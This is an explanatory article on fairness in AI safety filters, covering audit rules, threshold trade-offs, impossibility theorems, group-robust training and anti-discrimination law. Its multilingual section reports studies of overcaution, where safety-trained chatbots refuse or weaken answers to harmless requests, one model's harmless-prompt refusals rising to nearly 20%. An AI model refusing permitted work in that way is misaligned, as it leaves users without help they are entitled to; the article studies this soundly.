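This compares outcomes rather than errors, so it has the same weakness as comparing filters' flag rates. The city's rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and its guidance doesn't allow them to infer race with methods such as BISG. A small group may therefore never appear in the published results.

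Few employers have published audit reports. In a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found reports from 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its software doesn't influence hiring enough to be covered, and outsiders can't easily check that decision. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

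## Whether equal protection requires weaker protection overall

An audit can show that a filter misses more harm to one group than to another, but the developer still has to decide how to close the gap, and some remedies make the filter worse for other people. If the developer can only adjust thresholds, catching more harm to the badly served group means blocking more harmless content. Better training can avoid much of this tradeoff. In one set of experiments, it raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 12 to 47 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by one to four points.

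### Four ways to close the same gap

Suppose a filter scores posts for abuse. Scores for harmless posts follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whichever group the posts concern. Scores for abusive posts have the same spread, but their mean is 2.5 when the target is the majority and 1.5 when it is a minority, because the filter has learned less about abuse of the minority. The table compares a single threshold of 1.22 with four remedies.

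| Remedy | Recall, majority | Recall, minority | False alarms, majority | False alarms, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (threshold of 1.22 for everyone) | 90% | 61% | 11% | 11% |
| Threshold of 0.22 for everyone | 99% | 90% | 41% | 41% |
| Threshold of 0.22 for the minority only | 90% | 90% | 11% | 41% |
| Threshold of 2.22 for the majority only | 61% | 61% | 1% | 11% |
| Better model, threshold of 1.22 | 90% | 90% | 11% | 11% |

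Lowering the threshold for everyone, like widening the buffer in an age check, weakens nobody's protection from abuse, but the filter now blocks 41% of all harmless posts. It also still misses a larger share of the abuse aimed at the minority (10%) than of the abuse aimed at the majority (1.1%). The minority's miss rate is now about nine times the majority's, up from about four times before the change.

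Lowering the threshold only for posts about the minority equalises recall, but all the extra false alarms are for posts about that group, many of which its members wrote.

Raising the majority's threshold also equalises recall, by letting through 39% of the abuse aimed at the majority instead of 10%. This is levelling down, since the minority gains nothing. The only people who benefit are those who write harmless posts about the majority, because the filter blocks fewer of those posts.

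A better model that raises the minority's mean score from 1.5 to 2.5 closes the gap without making anyone worse off. Even an increase to 2.0 would raise the minority's recall to 78% without changing the threshold or the false alarm rate.

The trade-off in this example exists because the filter is worse at telling abuse from harmless posts when the posts are about the minority. If it were equally good at this for both groups but scored every post about the minority one point lower than a similar post about the majority, a threshold of 0.22 for the minority would produce 90% recall and 11% false alarms, and the developer wouldn't need a better model.

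### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two theorems can seem to prove that no filter can be fair to everyone, but what they rule out is narrower. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a system that gives each case a probability, and three conditions it might meet:

- Calibration within groups: a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harm in both groups, and likewise for every other score.
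- Balance for harmless cases: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance for harmful cases: their average score is the same in both groups.

They prove that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate.

The core of the proof is short. Let *p* be the share of a group's cases that are harmful, *x* the average score of its harmless cases and *y* the average score of its harmful ones. Calibration makes the average score in the group equal to *p*, so

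(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*, which gives *x* ÷ (1 − *y*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) must be the same too, which makes the base rates equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, so meeting the conditions only approximately doesn't avoid the problem.

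Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. For any group,

false alarm rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

Suppose 10% of posts about one group and 1% of posts about another are abusive, and a filter has 50% precision and 90% recall for both. The filter then wrongly flags 10% of the non-abusive posts about the first group and 0.9% of those about the second. These false alarm rates have to differ if precision and recall are equal across the groups but base rates are not.

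Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to receive a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Both findings can be true because the groups had different reoffending rates. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the tool had equal precision and equal recall for both groups, this difference alone would make the false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

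Neither theorem rules out equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues note earlier work showing that a classifier can have equal rates of misses and false alarms across groups if it does not have to be calibrated. The better model in the table has 90% recall and 11% false alarms for both groups, whatever their base rates. Its precision is about 47% for a group with a base rate of 10%, but about 8% for a group with a base rate of 1%. Unequal precision may be tolerable in a filter that only hides posts, but it matters more when a flag leads straight to a ban or a police report.

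The theorems also don't show that helping one group must hurt another, since they concern equality and not the number of mistakes. (When base rates are equal, a useless system that gives every case the same score meets all three of Kleinberg's conditions.)

The current filter separates abuse from harmless posts less well for the minority, so no choice of thresholds can give both groups the same recall and the same false alarm rate. The developer could equalise both rates only by deliberately making worse decisions about the majority, for example by ignoring some scores and deciding at random. Requiring the current filter to equalise both rates would therefore lead to levelling down.

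### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error over all examples, so large groups influence the result most. Group-robust training instead minimises error on whichever group currently has the highest average error. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this method on three tasks in which a clue gives the right answer for most examples but misleads on the rest. One task used pictures of birds. Most water birds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land.

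Group-robust training did little at first on two of the tasks. Large neural networks can memorise their training data, and once a model makes no training errors in any group, there is no worst group left to improve. The method worked once the researchers prevented memorisation by stopping training early or penalising large weights. The table compares ordinary training with group-robust training that stopped early.

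| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group-robust | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 97.3% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 91.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 82.5% | 81.4% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

The drop in average accuracy depended on how the model was trained. With a strong penalty instead of early stopping, worst-group accuracy on birds still reached 84.6%, and average accuracy fell only to 96.6%.

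Even a small fall in average accuracy can affect more people than the gain for the worst group does. In the hair task, blond men were the smallest group, at about 0.9% of the training photos. If they were also the worst group and the test photos had a similar mix, the model classified about 40 more blond men correctly in every 10,000 photos, but about 340 fewer other people. Someone who wants the fewest mistakes overall would reject that exchange, but someone who thinks 41% accuracy is unacceptable for any group might accept it.

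A simpler method is to balance the training data so that every group appears equally often. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared several versions of this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using four datasets, one of which consisted of online comments labelled toxic or not. On the comments, ordinary training got 61.3% right in the worst group. Drawing examples from small groups more often raised this to 72.0%, and discarding examples from the larger groups raised it to 71.8%, compared with 69.9% for group-robust training. Cutting four broad groups of comments to the size of the smallest would leave about 19% of the data, so the gain is hard to attribute to having more data. Group-robust training was clearly better only on the sentence task, at 78.0% against 69.6% for the better balancing method.

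Idrissi and colleagues didn't report average accuracy, so their results don't show whether the improvement lowered accuracy for other groups. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that a gap can close without a loss in accuracy. Their balanced retraining of an image-prompt filter removed the gap in false alarms between dialects, and average accuracy rose.

Choosing among trained models matters as much as training them. When Idrissi and colleagues selected the model with the best average accuracy instead of the best worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A company that has group labels for only a small sample of users should probably use them to choose a model.

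### Repairing a finished classifier

Developers often use classifiers they can't retrain. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, tested at Google, for reducing bias without retraining them. A small model takes 34 scores from three existing classifiers and produces its own scores for hate, violence, toxicity and sexual content.

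The researchers trained a first version of the small model, measured its average score for each group's safe and unsafe texts, and found that it relied heavily on two scores that were too high for some racial groups. They then rewrote the training texts to name other groups, sampled more from the groups with the largest errors, and retrained the model.

The second version treated matched texts more alike, and the variance in its scores when only the group changed fell by 66.2% for hate and 61.9% for violence. Its overall performance, a summary measure of precision and recall across thresholds, fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence on the original test set, but rose by 11% to 14% on a test set balanced across groups.

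Some examples suggest that the repair improved the ranking itself. The hate score for a request for advice for someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, and the score for a request for a letter threatening Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94. Changing the threshold couldn't have corrected both. However, the researchers picked these examples as successes, and language models wrote much of the data. The method also depends on the original classifiers, because if every useful score has the same bias, the small model has no less biased score to use.

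Equal scores aren't always better, as a method called FairToT shows. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) have a language model score the same sentence with different groups inserted. If the scores vary too much, they use a second prompt to instruct the model to judge the message without regard to the group and to keep its scores within 0.02 of each other. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on one dataset, the variance fell from about 0.11 to about 0.0001.

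Much of this fall comes from the model following its instructions. The second prompt also tells the model to adjust otherwise equal scores by −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn. Those adjustments alone have a variance of about 0.000067, and most of the study's final variances are between 0.000065 and 0.000075.

Ren and colleagues tested only hateful sentences and didn't measure accuracy, so a model that scored every sentence 0.02 would have looked almost perfectly fair while catching nothing. In their example, a sentence scored 0.88 when it was about Black people, 0.82 about immigrants and 0.69 about White people. After the correction, the scores were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.71. With a threshold of 0.70, the correction would extend protection to White people. At 0.75, the filter would have caught the sentence about Black people and immigrants before the correction, but would catch it for no group afterwards.

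Another common fix is to let a classifier abstain when it is unsure and send those cases to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five datasets, including one of toxic comments. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five, but the worst-off group benefited less than average or not at all. In a sentence-classification task, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In a hair-color task, the worst-off group's accuracy fell.

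Abstaining when unsure lowers a model's accuracy on a group if the model is confidently wrong about that group. For example, a model might get 40 of a group's 100 cases right and 60 wrong, and be unsure about 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. If it abstains on those 50, it has 10 right and 40 wrong, so its accuracy drops from 40% to 20%.

If reviewers decide the 50 uncertain cases correctly, the system's total mistakes still fall from 60 to 40. Review therefore doesn't have to harm the badly served group, but it helps that group less, because the worst mistakes never reach a reviewer. When Jones and colleagues started from group-robust models with similar accuracy for every group, abstention improved accuracy for all groups. That is a good reason to fix the model before adding human review.

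### Safety training in many languages

Safety training can also make a chatbot less helpful with harmless requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured that loss in six languages. They compared four open models with copies from which the refusal mechanism had been removed, using sensitive-sounding but harmless prompts. The "safety cost" is how often a judging model found the answer from the copy without safety training more helpful:

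safety cost in a language = share of comparisons that the copy wins

Safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English, and in many of them it also gave less protection from harmful answers. Where both happened, the greater loss of helpfulness did not bring greater safety, and better training could in principle improve both. Refusals explain only part of the loss. On two of the three prompt sets, the safety-trained models refused few extra requests but often gave less detailed or less practical answers.

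Qwen3 was an exception. Its copy won 57.4% of comparisons in English and an average of 47.9% in four other languages. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 examples were English safety data or ordinary instructions. The version trained on ordinary instructions won 57.9% of comparisons in English and 41.6% elsewhere. For the released model, they attribute the small loss of helpfulness outside English to weak safety training in those languages. Comparing only helpfulness would therefore make speakers of those languages seem better off.

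Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested whether more multilingual data can improve both safety and helpfulness. To create closely matched prompts, they replaced the harmful phrase in each English prompt with a blank, translated the rest, and filled the blank with harmful or harmless phrases. They then used these prompts to train models in two stages, first on examples of refusals and helpful answers, then on comparisons between each model's own better and worse answers. The table shows averages across up to 60 languages for four chat models, before this training and after both stages.

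| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Score on a maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

Both Apertus models improved on both kinds of error, as the better model does in the worked example. Olmo became much safer but also refused far more harmless prompts. The first stage raised its refusals to 28.4%, and the second only partly reversed the increase. These rates may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

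All four models got worse at maths, which is a loss for every user. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the causes were the quality of the general instructions they mixed in and the strength of the first training stage, so safety training may not always lead to this decline. The improvement in safety was nearly as large in languages missing from the training data.

Larger models may lose less ability from refusal training. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), they had only minor losses in general knowledge and fluency. However, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Not Universal* that larger models had wider gaps in how well they protected different target groups.

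### Choosing when a trade-off remains

A developer may have to run an imperfect filter for months before a better model is ready. What it should do until then depends on what it owes each group, and people defend at least four answers to that question. The numbers below use the worked example, in which 1% of the posts about each group are abusive and 95% of all posts are about the majority.

**Equalising error rates** expresses the idea that people shouldn't be less safe because of who they are. If the rule covers only misses, raising the minority's recall to 90% and lowering the majority's to 61% both satisfy it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the "levelling down objection". If equality were valuable in itself, a change that made people equal by hurting some and helping nobody would be better in one respect.

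In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods in practice reach equality by "levelling down", which means making either every group or the better-served groups worse off. They attribute this to "strict egalitarianism by default", in which researchers measure fairness only as a difference between groups, so their methods can aim only to reduce that difference. This conflicts with the field's apparent purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose looking at the harm each group suffers instead, and say the field doesn't currently report the information needed to justify levelling down.

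Their criticism fits FairToT well, because its measures could improve even if the filter caught less of the abuse aimed at every group. It fits the Google repair less well, because its researchers also reported performance. At a minimum, a study that claims to have closed a gap should publish both groups' error rates before and after the change.

**Prevent the most harm in total.** Here, this rule benefits the minority. A post about the minority that scores 1.22 has about a 2.0% chance of being abusive, compared with 0.9% for a post about the majority with the same score. Thresholds of 0.75 for the minority and 1.25 for the majority would catch about 30 more of the 10,000 abusive posts in every million, with almost the same number of false alarms. The minority's recall would rise from 61% to 77%, and the majority's would fall from 90% to 89%.

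The result depends on how common abuse is. If only 0.1% of posts about the minority were abusive, the same rule would set that group's threshold at about 2.3, and the filter would catch only about 21% of the abuse aimed at it. A developer who looks only at the total can therefore leave a rarely attacked group with little protection.

**Giving priority to the worst-off** means treating harm prevention as more important when the victim is already badly served. If a missed attack on the minority counts twice as much as one on the majority, the minority's threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.29, which raises recall to 89% and false alarms to 39%. Facebook's re-ranking of hate speech had a similar rationale. The rule becomes less clear when members of the minority also write the posts that the filter wrongly blocks. If those false alarms count double too, the two weights cancel and the threshold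 returns to 0.75.

A developer could guarantee everyone a minimum by promising to catch at least 75% of the abuse aimed at any group. In the example, this requires a threshold of about 0.83 for the minority and produces a false alarm rate of 20%, half the rate at 90% recall. If false alarms must also stay below 15%, the existing filter can't meet the guarantee. The developer would have to improve the model before launch, raising the minority's mean score from 1.5 to about 1.7.

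A minimum that covers both errors is probably the most useful of these rules for a safety measure, because a developer can't meet it by making the filter worse for the majority. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and a low minimum permits large gaps above it, so the developer would still need to publish each group's rates. For rare and extreme harms, such as help with a biological weapon, even a few misses may be unacceptable, so a rule about total harm is more suitable.

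### The law on separate thresholds

Whether a developer may set a separate threshold for a group depends on what the threshold decides and whose traits it uses. US law is strictest about employment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs for applicants because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. So an employer whose screening software underrates women can't correct the error by lowering the passing score for them.

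Retraining a model on better data should be easier to defend legally than changing its decisions by group afterwards, by analogy with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. The court objected to discarding results because of race after people had taken the exam, but said employers may consider in advance how to design a test that is fair to everyone. Courts have had little occasion to apply this distinction to safety filters.

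A hate-speech filter is different because a lower threshold for posts that attack Black people depends on what a post says, not on the author's race. The equal protection clause of the US Constitution binds governments, not private platforms, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. American platforms therefore have wide freedom to set thresholds based on which group a post attacks. They would face more legal risk if they estimated each author's race and moderated accordingly.

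Separate thresholds are harder to justify for age checks because they would depend on the customer's own sex or origin. European law generally forbids sex and race discrimination in the supply of goods and services. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's highest court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices, although the insurers had statistics to support the difference. An operator that asked every woman under 31 for ID but only men under 25 could expect a similar challenge, even if its software overestimated girls' ages more often. European law allows some measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages, but an operator would have to show that this exception covered extra checks on young women.

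Thresholds that vary by language carry less legal risk, since the software can detect the language from the message and needs no record of the user's background. US civil rights statutes don't list language as a protected trait, but courts sometimes treat rules about language as discrimination by national origin, so a platform that blocked far more harmless posts in Spanish than in English could have to explain why.
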